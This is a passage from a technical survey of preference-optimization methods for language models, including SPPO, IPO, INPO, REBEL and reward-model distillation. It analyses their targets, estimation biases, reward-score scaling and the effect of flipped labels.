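At η = 2, log Z_t is about 1.11 and the constant is 1, so using the constant changes little. At η = 10, log Z_t is about 7.04 and the constant is 5. The target for A is then 3.12, but A starts with probability one third, so its log-ratio cannot exceed log 3 ≈ 1.10 and no policy can meet all three targets. The policy that minimizes the squared loss falls short of each target in proportion to π(y)/π_t(y), so most of the shortfall is on the response whose probability grew the most. The constant therefore makes the update weaker than the η in the formula suggests, and leaves B with six times the probability it should have.

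Wu and colleagues justify η/2 with a limiting case in which a coin flip settles every preference between two responses. All win rates then approach one half as K grows, and log Z_t approaches η/2. They also consider the opposite case, in which the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins. There log Z_t approaches log((e^η − 1)/η), which is 0.54η at η = 1 but almost η at η = 1,000. They chose the coin-flip value because human preferences can be inconsistent, but suggest that the constant could be tuned instead. The coin-flip limit also requires K to be large compared with η², and five responses are far too few at η = 1,000.

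### Targets in the hundreds

With K = 5, a response that beats the other four and ties with itself has an estimated win rate of 0.9. At η = 1,000, its target log-ratio is 400, and the target for a response that loses to the other four is −400. Even an estimate of 0.6 gives a target of 100, which means multiplying the response's probability by about 10^43. A target of 400 is often impossible to reach. If a 400-token response has an average log-probability of log 0.5 per token, its total log-probability is −277, so even raising its probability to one would give a log-ratio of only 277.

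Training stops long before it fits such targets. Wu and colleagues pass the model from the first epoch of each round on to the next round, and their learning rate is small. All log-ratios are zero at the start of a round, so the gradient for a response y is

$$-2\eta\,\big(\hat w(y)-\tfrac12\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

In this regime, the target acts more as a weight than as a value to reach, and training pushes a response up or down in proportion to its win margin. This is a form of policy gradient, the reinforcement learning method that raises the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score. Subtracting a constant (a baseline) from every score does not change the expected policy gradient, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the policy's own responses, but it can reduce the gradient's variance. Wu and colleagues make this connection to policy gradients and conclude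 that the constant need not be exact.

The argument is sound for the first step of a round if training uses every sampled response. It weakens as the policy moves away from π_t, and in practice SPPO does not use every response. An experiment with η = 1,000 is therefore weak evidence about which policy minimizes the loss and about whether η/2 approximates log Z_t well.

### Errors in the win rate

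Sampling affects ŵ in two ways. Each response's average includes a comparison with itself, which always counts as one half, so for a given response the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w(y)]-\tfrac12=\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)\Big(w_t(y)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

This has the same effect as multiplying η by 1 − 1/K, which lowers it from 1,000 to 800 at K = 5 and to 500 at K = 2. The estimate also depends on which opponents are in the sample. B's true win rate in the example is 0.43, and its estimates at K = 5 have a standard deviation of 0.11 around a mean of 0.44. With unlimited data, the squared loss would average this noise away, but a language model seldom produces the same long response twice, so most responses have only one estimate.

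Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters by estimating win rates from only two of the five responses, the best- and worst-scored. After three rounds, the model's length-adjusted score on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 was 28.26%, compared with 28.53% when all five were used. They conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimates. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise. Using fewer responses also shrinks the targets, because each response is compared with itself as well, and both versions still used all five responses to choose the pair.

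Increasing K doesn't correct errors in the preference model, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong win rate. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of SPPO's selected pairs with a separate text-embedding model and found that PairRM still gave large win margins to pairs with a similarity above 0.9. Some of these margins may be right, since one wrong digit can ruin an otherwise identical solution. But a well-calibrated preference model would probably be less confident, on average, about near-duplicates than about responses that clearly differ.

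### Keeping only the best and the worst

SPPO's experiments train on only two of the five responses to each prompt, the ones with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores, to match earlier work that trained on pairs. The experiments use the same comparisons to choose these responses and to set their targets, which biases the targets even if the preference model makes no mistakes.

Suppose that the responses have a strict order and the better one always wins. True win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of five responses has an average true win rate of 5/6 ≈ 0.83, but its estimate is always 0.9. The worst averages 0.17 and always gets 0.1. A response with true win rate u is the best of its five with probability u⁴ and the worst with probability (1 − u)⁴, so the average estimate among the cases where it is kept is

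$$\frac{0.9\,u^4+0.1\,(1-u)^4}{u^4+(1-u)^4}.$$

A response with a true win rate of 0.6 therefore receives an average estimate of 0.77, and one with 0.7 receives 0.87. Training on all five would have given 0.58 and 0.66. Even unlimited data would not correct this, because the regression learns the average target among the responses that were kept. Selection changes the relationship between true win rate and target from a straight line to nearly a step, so almost every response above the median has a target near the maximum.

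Noise in the estimated win rates adds to the problem. If five responses are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate averages about 0.62 and the lowest 0.38. At η = 1,000, two responses of the same quality then get targets of about +116 and −116. Comparing the two selected responses with a fresh sample of opponents would remove the bias that comes from sampling, but not the bias from a preference model that consistently overrates some feature of the text. Selecting the highest and lowest estimates also favours responses where the preference model's errors are large.

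### Reaching equilibria with binary labels

Estimating win rates is not the only way to find an equilibrium. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, start from the ordinary IPO loss and draw both responses from the policy being trained instead of from a fixed dataset. The reference policy stays at the starting model. In this method, online IPO, the opponent distribution μ from the previous section becomes the current policy π, so training can only settle at a policy that satisfies

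$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_\pi(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where w_π(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which both players also pay a KL penalty of strength β for leaving the reference policy.

In the three-response example with β = 0.275, the equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.73, 0.15 and 0.11, compared with 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 for the win-rate tilt against a uniform opponent. B's probability falls because most of the opponent's responses are now A, and B does little better than C against A. Unlike exact SPPO, online IPO does not end with a policy that always answers A, because its reference policy stays fixed.

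Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of online IPO has the same direction as the self-play policy gradient in this game. SPPO's expected gradient also has this direction at the start of its first round, when the policy and the reference are the same, if it uses every sampled response. On fresh data, fitting pairs and fitting single responses therefore push the policy in the same direction on average. They can still differ in variance and in their results when training reuses a limited set of responses.

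A variant called IPO-MD keeps the comparisons closer to the starting model π_ref by drawing both responses from a mixture proportional to π^{1−α}π_ref^α, with α between 0 and 1. At the fixed point, this mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, β/(1 − α). Sampling whole responses from the mixture is infeasible, so the experiments mix the next-token predictions of π and π_ref at each step, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

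Neither method needs an estimated win rate for any response, but the experiments use the preference model's probability p for each pair rather than a binary label. The loss includes each pair in both orders, with weights p and 1 − p. This amounts to regressing the log-ratio gap on the mean of the binary targets, (p − ½)/β, which removes the randomness of the label and leaves only the randomness of which responses were sampled.

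### INPO and the case against estimation

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, combine binary labels with training in rounds. Their method, INPO, has one penalty of strength β that keeps each new policy near the current one, and another of strength τ that keeps it near the starting model. (They write η for what is β here.) The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\beta}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_t(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

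The reference is now a mixture of the starting model and the current policy. Let h_t(y, y′) be the log-ratio gap measured against this mixture. The exact update makes it equal to (w_t(y) − w_t(y′))/β. If both responses are independent draws from π_t, the argument that replaced win rates with labels in IPO applies again, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{INPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_t(y_w,y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

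At a fixed point, β drops out and the policy satisfies the same equation as online IPO, with τ in place of β. The second penalty also helps convergence. Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy approaches the equilibrium at a rate of 1/T if β grows each round, so the averaging in SPPO's theorem is unnecessary. Their experiments instead run for three rounds with β fixed at 0.005 and τ at one third of that. With a constant β, their bound contains a term of at least 8/β², which is 320,000 here, so the bound is no more informative about these experiments than SPPO's theorem is about SPPO's experiments.

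Zhang and colleagues argue that estimating win rates accurately takes many comparisons, and that avoiding the estimates may prevent a loss of performance. The first point is clear, since comparing eight responses with one another takes 28 comparisons, while the knockout tournament that INPO uses to find the best and worst takes 11. The argument about performance is weaker. A binary label is unbiased for this purpose only because its errors cancel over many pairs, and on any one pair it is much noisier than an average over several opponents. It also repeats every mistake of the preference model that supplies it.

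The practical version also does not meet the conditions of the proof. The best and worst of eight responses are not independent draws, and Zhang and colleagues discard pairs in which the supposed worst response beats the supposed best. The fitted log-ratios may therefore not correspond to win rates against π_t. Every remaining pair has the same target gap, 1/(2 × 0.005) = 100. By comparison, Calandriello and colleagues tried values of β from 0.1 to 10, which give binary targets from 5 down to 0.05.

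### The case for fitting each response separately

Wu and colleagues object to pairwise losses because these losses constrain only the gap between winner and loser, so the winner's probability can fall during training. In the previous section's example, β is 0.5 and the winner and loser start at probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. If the winner is preferred with probability 1, SPPO with K = 2 sets the log-ratio targets at +0.5 for the winner and −0.5 for the loser. Many policies have zero IPO loss in this example, and SPPO's targets select the one that gives the winner a probability of 0.033 and the loser 0.0061.

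Because SPPO fits each response separately, it needs a value for log Z_t. The exact update can lower the probability of a response that wins more than half its comparisons. If responses have a strict order and η = 10, log Z_t is about 7.70, so a response gains probability only if its win rate exceeds 0.77. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should have a log-ratio of −1.70, but SPPO's target is +1 because it replaces log Z_t with the constant η/2 = 5. Fitting responses separately stops the probabilities of a pair from drifting together, but this constant, rather than the game, sets the level at which they are held.

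The objection does not apply to the population loss. Zhang and colleagues prove that their loss has a unique minimizer among policies with the same support as the reference, as Azar and colleagues did for IPO. The dispute is about how a network behaves when trained on one or two responses per prompt, and neither proof settles that.

### Later changes to the target

Several later methods change SPPO's target or add to its loss. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the moving reference policy by keeping SPPO's squared loss, including the constant ½, and adding a penalty for distance from the starting model. If the penalty is λ·KL(π‖π_ref), its gradient at the start of a round has the same average effect as lowering each target by (λ/2)·log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)). Responses that have already gained a lot of probability then need a higher win rate to gain more.

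Tang and colleagues argue that using the constant reduces variance, because estimating the average from a small batch would add error. They prove that the last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, but their proof covers only updates on data from the current policy. When they extended SPPO to nine rounds, the third round produced the best model. They hypothesize that the later decline came from over-optimization, in which the policy exploits errors in the preference model.

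S-SPPO, the method of Chen and colleagues, changes the target itself. It measures the similarity S of the two selected responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrinks the estimated win rate towards one half:

$$\hat w_c(y)=\tfrac12+(1-S)\Big(\hat w(y)-\tfrac12\Big).$$

An estimate of 0.9 becomes 0.54 when S is 0.9, which at η = 1,000 cuts the target from 400 to 40. Because similarity is symmetric, the adjusted probabilities for a pair still sum to one and the game still has an equilibrium. But that equilibrium reflects the adjusted preferences, so a small difference in wording that matters, such as a missing "not", counts for less than it should. In an ablation on Llama-3-8B, the adjustment alone raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score in the third round from 44.79% to 46.16%. Since responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, the adjustment also lowers the average size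 of the targets. Part of the gain could therefore come from effectively using a smaller η, which the ablation does not test.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (MNPO; Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the opponent, scoring each response by its average win rate against several policies, which may include earlier versions of the model. This is equivalent to facing a single opponent that uses one of the policies, chosen at random for each comparison. The reference policy becomes the normalized geometric mean of the opponents.

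MNPO then replaces the averaged win rates with binary labels, as INPO does, but its printed formulas are inconsistent. The update multiplies the win rate by η, so the matching target for a labelled pair would be η/2. The loss uses 1/(2η) instead, which equals η/2 only at η = 1 and reverses the effect of raising η. The labels also come from pairs that the current policy generates, so they reflect win rates against that policy. They can replace the averaged win rates only if averaging over the other opponents would not change the win-rate gaps between responses.

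## What reward-model score differences lead to

A reward model scores each response on its own. Fitting log-ratio gaps to differences between these scores leads to the reward tilt, which doesn't depend on which responses were compared. Labels and win rates measure how a response fares against others, so the policy they lead to changes with the responses used for comparison. The policy fitted to score differences reproduces the scores along with their errors, so its quality is limited by their accuracy.

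### The loss and its minimizer

Let r(y) be the reward model's score and ρ the distribution that supplies pairs of responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\rho}\Big[\big(r(y)-r(y')-\beta\,h(y,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Dividing by β² gives the familiar form, in which the target for the log-ratio gap is (r(y) − r(y′))/β. The pairs don't need preference labels, because the reward model can score any two responses.

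The reward tilt has zero loss, because its gaps equal the targets exactly. If ρ gives every pair positive probability, no other policy has zero loss. To see why, suppose that π does. Then βh(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) for every pair. Hold y′ fixed and collect everything that does not involve y into a constant c:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)}{\beta}+c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi(y)=e^{c}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

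Probabilities sum to one, so e^c must equal 1/Z, and π is the reward tilt.

A training loss near zero therefore indicates a good fit, unlike in IPO. How often each pair occurs also makes no difference, because reward differences add up, so the targets never conflict and the fit doesn't have to trade off errors on different pairs. If the data for the three-response example never compare A with C, IPO gets the gap between them wrong. Reward distillation at β = 2 fits gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 to the other two pairs, which sum to 2, the correct gap between A and C.

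*A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) presents the finite target as a correction to DPO, arguing that DPO's loss favours an infinite gap and so contradicts DPO's own theory. The objection applies only to pairs whose labels all agree, which includes every pair with a single label.

### What the theorem assumes

Fisch and colleagues prove this result in Theorem 1. They assume that the reference policy gives every response positive probability, that ρ covers every pair, that the reward is deterministic and finite, and that the minimization runs over all possible policies.

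The condition on the reference policy usually holds, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. It fails if the reference model samples only from, for example, the fifty most likely tokens. The log-ratio of an excluded response then has a zero in its denominator, so the loss is undefined for any pair that contains that response. The theorem holds again if such responses are left out of both the pairs and the policy.

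Training data cannot cover every pair of responses. Comparisons that link all the responses would be enough, but a prompt may come with only two. Zero loss then fixes only the ratio of their probabilities, as in IPO. Fisch and colleagues show that, for a single pair and a given probability of the winner, the best probability for the loser is above zero. Their conclusion that distillation avoids DPO's degenerate solutions holds for those that give the loser zero probability, but the loss still allows both probabilities to fall together, which is another fault they find in DPO. Scoring more pairs helps and requires no human labelling.

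The scores do not have to be deterministic. If a response's score varies from one query to the next, the squared loss recovers the mean difference, and the minimizer is the tilted distribution whose score is the mean reward. This result no longer holds if a response's mean score depends on the response it is paired with, for instance because the judge sees both. The mean difference between A and B plus that between B and C may then not equal that between A and C, and the fit becomes a projection like IPO's.

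DPO runs into trouble when one response always wins, because the reward difference is then infinite. A trained reward model avoids this case by outputting finite numbers, which Fisch and colleagues count as a form of regularization. But the size of those numbers depends partly on how the reward model was trained. A flexible reward model fitted by maximum likelihood to pairs with one label each would also drive its score differences towards infinity, unless early stopping, limited capacity or an explicit penalty prevented it. Distillation moves the problem from the policy to the reward model, where developers can at least inspect the scores before they train on them.

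### Whether IPO is a special case

Fisch and colleagues describe their theorem as a strict generalization of IPO, which they obtain by setting the winner's reward to 1 and the loser's to 0. The resulting loss has IPO's form, but its target is 1/β instead of 1/(2β). Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, avoid this discrepancy by setting the reward difference to ½ for IPO.

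However, the theorem does not carry over, because it requires each response to have a fixed reward, and whether a response wins depends on the particular comparison. In the three-response example, B wins 73% of its comparisons with C but only 5% of those with A. With three or more responses, this reward cannot meet the theorem's conditions. It takes only two values, so at least two responses must have the same reward, yet the winner of a comparison between them should have a reward higher by 1. If every response appears in only one record, the reward is well defined, but the pairs do not cover the response space. With unlimited data from independent draws, the loss leads to a win-rate tilt, by Azar and colleagues' proof.

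### REBEL

REBEL applies the same loss in rounds. In round t, Gao and colleagues sample one response y from the current policy π_t and a second response y′ from a base distribution μ, which may be a fixed dataset or π_t itself. They score both and choose the next policy to minimize

$$\sum\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right]-\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\right)^2.$$

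If the regression is exact for every pair, then π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)e^{r(y)/β}, as proved above. This is mirror descent, an optimization method that improves the policy while penalizing its KL divergence from the previous one. SPPO is based on the same update, but replaces the fixed reward with a win rate that changes with the policy.

After T exact rounds, the policy is proportional to π_0(y)e^{Tr(y)/β}, the same as after a single round at β/T. In the three-response example at β = 2, A's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.74, 0.94 and 0.99 over three rounds, and it approaches one with further rounds.

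In their summarization experiments, Gao and colleagues counter this by subtracting γ·log(π_t(y)/π_0(y)) from the reward, with γ = 0.05. Another exact round then leaves the policy unchanged only if the adjusted reward is the same for all responses. The fixed point is therefore the reward tilt of the starting model with strength γ. The β in the loss, which was 1, affects how fast training approaches the fixed point but doesn't change the fixed point itself.

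No real regression is exact on every pair, so Gao and colleagues also prove a bound that requires accuracy only on average. Suppose that in every round the expected squared error of the fit is at most δ, in squared reward units, on pairs drawn as above. Let π\* be any policy to compare with, and let C be the largest value of π\*(y)/μ(y). If the starting policy is uniform over the set of responses 𝒴 and the step size suits T, the average reward shortfall over the T rounds satisfies

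$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\Big)\;\le\;2A\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{Y}|}{T}}+\sqrt{10\,C\,\delta},$$

where A limits how far a response's fitted reward can be from the policy's average. At least one round's policy does as well as the average. The first term is the cost of stopping after T rounds. The second is the regression error, which C inflates because the fit may be worse on the responses that π\* favours than on those in the training data.

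The theorem reduces a reinforcement learning problem to the quality of a regression, but its bound requires values far from those seen in practice. For responses of a hundred tokens and A = 1, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes about 460,000 rounds. The proof uses ln|𝒴| in place of the KL divergence of π\* from the starting policy. A divergence of 30, close to what Gao and colleagues measured after summarization training, would reduce the requirement to 12,000 rounds. C is harder to control. If π\* makes each token of some hundred-token response 10% more likely than μ does, C is at least 1.1^100 ≈ 13,800, and δ must be below 10⁻⁷ for the second term to reach 0.1. The bound also applies only to the reward model's scores, not to whether people would agree with them.

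For one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues generated five responses per prompt and kept those with the highest and lowest scores. The same selection distorts SPPO's targets, but with a deterministic reward it changes only which pairs occur. This does weaken the training data's coverage of the current policy, which the theorem requires. Gao and colleagues argue that worst-of-five sampling still provides that coverage. This is formally true, but in the example A would be the worst of five only if all five responses were A. Under a uniform policy, that makes A 81 times rarer than in ordinary sampling. A top response with a probability of one in a million would be 10^24 times rarer.

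### A general form

Sun and colleagues, a group at NVIDIA, place these methods in a framework they call reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). It compares the policy's own reward difference with a multiple a of the reward model's:

$$\mathbb{D}\big[\,\beta\,h(y,y')\;\big\|\;a\,\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big],$$

where 𝔻 is any measure of distance between two numbers. The squared-loss version uses half the squared difference, which for a = 1 is half the distillation loss. The other main version converts both numbers to preference probabilities with the function σ and takes the KL divergence between them. DPO then corresponds to an infinite reward difference.

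Both distances are zero only when βh equals the scaled reward difference. They therefore share a minimizer, the reward tilt with strength β/a, if coverage is full and the policy is unrestricted. They differ in how they weight errors away from that minimizer. The KL version is 0.120 when the target is 0 and the fit is 1, but only 0.0066 when the target is 4 and the fit is 5, because both of the latter values correspond to near-certain preferences. The squared loss is 0.5 in both cases, so it gives much more relative weight to pairs whose order is already clear.

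In one of the framework's special cases, the score r is the win rate against the current policy instead of a reward model's output. Gao and colleagues extend REBEL in the same way to preferences that no reward function can represent. Sun and colleagues extend the squared loss to several responses, comparing each with the average of the others. On fresh samples from the policy, with a = 1, this loss's gradient is identical to that of RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that uses the same average as a baseline.

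### What the scores preserve and what they import

Score differences preserve the strength of a preference. The target is 3/β for A over B and 1/β for B over C, whereas IPO with one label per pair gives both the same target. IPO's target for a pair also changes sign with the label, while a deterministic reward model's target for that pair has zero variance. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't directly record preference strength, so the reward model has to estimate it by generalizing across pairs.

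Because the reward model's scores are repeatable, its errors are too. If its score is r(y) + b(y), where r is now the true reward and b the error, the minimizer is the correct reward tilt multiplied by e^{b(y)/β} and renormalized. Suppose the model overrates C by 2 points, perhaps because C is long. At β = 2, the policy's probabilities for A, B and C become 0.63, 0.14 and 0.23 instead of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, so C overtakes B. Training on more data scored by the same model would bring the policy closer to these distorted probabilities.

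*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives an identity that measures the damage. Write r\* for the true reward and r̃ for the model's score. The gain in true reward from moving to the policy π̃ tilted by r̃ is a covariance under the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r^*]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^*(y),\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}}{\tilde Z}\right).$$

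In the example, the error lowers the gain from 1.44 to 0.99. If the model scored C at 5 instead of 2, the covariance would be negative, and the policy's average true reward would be 1.47, below the reference policy's 1.67. A lower β would reduce that average further, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, including any that are high by mistake.

Sun and colleagues treated a large reward model as the ground truth, fitted a second reward model to its preferences, and trained policies online against the second. During training, the policies' scores kept rising under the second model but fell under the first. Flipped labels also affect reward models, as the next section explains.

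### The scale of the scores

Multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. The table shows the result for the three-response example with β fixed at 2.

| Scores of A, B, C | Target gap, A over B | Policy | β giving the same policy with scores 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.543, 0.257, 0.200 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 0.736, 0.164, 0.100 | 2 |
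| 8, 2, 0 | 3 | 0.936, 0.047, 0.017 | 1 |
| 40, 10, 0 | 15 | 1.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.2 |

All four reward models rank the responses identically, so they would have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, a common measure of reward-model quality. Yet at the same β, their scores produce anything from a mild preference for A to near-certainty. In a correctly fitted Bradley-Terry model, a score difference of 1 means odds of e to 1. Regularization shrinks score differences and overfitting inflates them, while a model trained on absolute ratings uses the units of the rating scale.

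A value of β therefore means little unless you know which reward model it was used with. In their chat experiments, Gao and colleagues used unnormalized scores from two reward models. They set η = 1/β to 1 with one model, and to 10^6, 10^4 and 10^2 in successive rounds with the other. At η = 10^6, a score difference of 0.01 gives a target gap of 10,000. Training could not reach such a target, so it acts as a weight, as in SPPO at η = 1,000.

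Tuning β on a validation set can compensate for a uniform change in the scale of the reward scores, but not for a reward model that spreads its scores widely on some prompts and narrowly on others, because the effective β then differs from prompt to prompt. Win rates partly avoid this problem because they always lie between 0 and 1.

### Pessimistic distillation

One response to unreliable scores is to use several reward models and optimize for the least favourable. Fisch and colleagues define a set 𝒮 of plausible reward models and maximize

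$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\Big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Measuring the gain over the reference policy removes constant offsets between the models. According to their Theorem 2, the solution is whichever model's reward tilt has the smallest KL(π_ref‖π). This is the reverse of the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref).

The theorem's proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which is valid if averages of models in 𝒮 also belong to 𝒮. A finite list of reward models generally fails this condition. Suppose there are two responses, a uniform reference policy, and two models that score the responses (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any move away from the reference policy lowers the expected score under one of the models, so the best pessimistic policy is the reference policy. The theorem would instead select the tilt of one of the two models.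 Adding the models' averages to 𝒮 fixes this, because their equal-weight average scores both responses 0.5 and its tilt is the reference policy.

The loss used in training is a relaxation:

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{S}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{distill}}(r,\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

In each small batch, the policy fits whichever reward model it already matches best, while the KL term pulls it towards the reference. With a single reward model, this amounts to pessimism over all models whose score differences are, on average, close to that model's. Any average of models in this set is also in the set, so the objection above does not apply. The KL term also limits the drift that distillation alone allows, because it grows without bound as the policy's probability of any response the reference can produce goes to zero.

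The result depends heavily on the choice of 𝒮. Fisch and colleagues note that a small set may contain no good reward model, while a very rich one keeps the policy at the reference policy. Pessimism also cannot remove an error that all the reward models share, so for their experiment on length-biased preferences, Fisch and colleagues trained the ensemble's members on data with different length biases.

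### Distributionally robust REBEL

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, vary the data instead of the reward model. They treat each observed reward difference as the true difference plus noise with mean zero, and minimize REBEL's squared loss under the worst distribution within a set distance of the training distribution. Each of three distance measures leads to its own algorithm:

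- With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data points have to move, the algorithm adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when the data change.
- With the KL divergence, it weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so the worst-fitted pairs count most.
- With the χ² divergence, it finds a threshold for each batch and concentrates on pairs whose loss exceeds it.

If the scores are deterministic and the policy fits every pair, neither reweighting the losses nor adding the Wasserstein penalty changes the solution. Every loss is zero, so the weights have no effect, and the penalty is zero because the gradient of a squared error is zero where the error is zero. The minimizer is still the reward tilt of the reward model's scores, including any systematic errors in them. The assumption of mean-zero noise rules out such errors.

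The methods differ from REBEL when some error remains, and can then move the fit away from the mean. For example, if a target is 1 with probability 0.73 and 0 otherwise, an ordinary squared loss gives the mean, 0.73. KL weighting at τ = 1 gives about 0.66 if each step treats the weights as fixed, because the rarer outcome has the larger error and so gets extra weight.

Sahu and Wells prove that, for log-linear policies with d parameters and n pairs per round, the squared parameter error of the Wasserstein and KL versions shrinks roughly as d/n, compared with √(d/n) in earlier analyses of robust DPO. They conjecture the same rate for the χ² version. The error is the distance from the minimizer of the robust objective with unlimited data, so the result does not bound the distance between that minimizer and the reward tilt.

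In one experiment, Sahu and Wells trained GPT-2 with a reward made up of 10% anger and 90% fear, as scored by an emotion classifier, and then evaluated it under other mixtures. The scores of DPO and REBEL fell linearly as the share of anger rose, which Sahu and Wells read as a sign of over-optimization. But any fixed policy's score under a weighted average of two rewards is linear in the weight, so the methods can differ only in the height and slope of the line. The χ² version kept a high score across the whole range. A flat, high line means that the policy does about equally well on both emotions, even though training gave fear nine times the weight of anger.

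## How label noise moves the policy when data are unlimited

With unlimited data, a squared loss recovers the average of its regression target, so noise changes the policy only if it changes that average. Wrong preference labels change it, but random scatter in a reward score does not. The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they are spread evenly across all comparisons or favour particular responses.

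### Noise that averages to zero

Noise that averages zero for every pair adds only a constant to the expected squared loss, so the population minimizer stays the same, even if some targets are noisier than others. Noise that averages zero only over the whole dataset can still change the minimizer. Selection can give the noise a nonzero average for some pairs, as it does when SPPO keeps only the responses with the highest and lowest estimated win rates.

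Methods that exponentiate a noisy score before fitting lack this protection. One such method is weighted maximum likelihood, which trains on responses from the reference policy and weights each by e^{r/β}. With exact scores it also produces the reward tilt. With scores r + ξ, where the noise ξ averages zero, the average weight of a response is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(r+\xi)/\beta}\big]=e^{r/\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\xi/\beta}\big]\;\ge\;e^{r/\beta},$$

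because a lucky overestimate adds more to the weight than an equal underestimate removes. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the extra factor is e^{s²/(2β²)}. Take the three-response example at β = 2. If only C's score is noisy, with s = 2, its weight grows by a factor of e^{0.5} ≈ 1.65. That is exactly B's advantage over C, so the two end up equally likely. At β = 1, C would be 2.7 times as likely as B, although its average score is still the lower one. The squared loss gives the correct reward tilt in both cases.

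### Uniform flips in IPO

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, model wrong labels as random flips that swap the winner and loser with the same probability ε < ½ for every pair of responses. These errors do not average to zero. If y always beats y′, for example, every flip lowers the target for h(y, y′).

The effect on IPO takes one line of algebra, which does not come from a paper. Let h be the log-ratio gap of the true winner over the true loser. The target is 1/(2β) with probability 1 − ε and −1/(2β) with probability ε, so the expected loss is

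$$(1-\varepsilon)\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\varepsilon\Big(h+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2=\Big(h-\frac{1-2\varepsilon}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\beta^2}.$$

The last term is a constant, and the rest is the ordinary IPO loss with β/(1 − 2ε) in place of β. Training IPO on flipped labels therefore minimizes the same loss, up to that constant, as training it on clean labels with stronger regularization. This holds for every policy, so it applies to neural networks as well as to unrestricted policies, however the developer chose the pairs.

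If the two responses are independent draws from μ, the same result follows from the win rates. A flip turns a preference probability p into ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and averaging over opponents turns each win rate w(y) into ε + (1 − 2ε)w(y). The ε cancels between two responses, which leaves

$$h^*(y,y')=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}.$$

The policy is the win-rate tilt with strength β/(1 − 2ε). The table shows this policy for the three-response example at β = 0.275, with the average true reward in the last column.

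| Flip rate ε | Equivalent β with clean labels | Policy for A, B, C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.275 | 0.72, 0.18, 0.10 | 3.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.65, 0.21, 0.13 | 2.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.458 | 0.58, 0.25, 0.17 | 2.56 |
| 0.4 | 1.375 | 0.41, 0.31, 0.28 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 |

Flipped labels pull the policy back towards the reference, but they don't change the order of its log-ratios until the flip rate ε reaches one half, where the labels contain no information. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a policy's log-ratios rank the responses as the true reward does, its average true reward is higher than the reference policy's. The proof assumes only that the reference can produce every response and that not all rewards are equal.

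A restricted model may not preserve the ranking. For log-linear policies, as for unrestricted ones, the solution only shrinks towards the reference. A neural network trained at a higher β could learn a somewhat different ranking, but this would be an effect of β, and training on clean labels at the same β would reproduce it.

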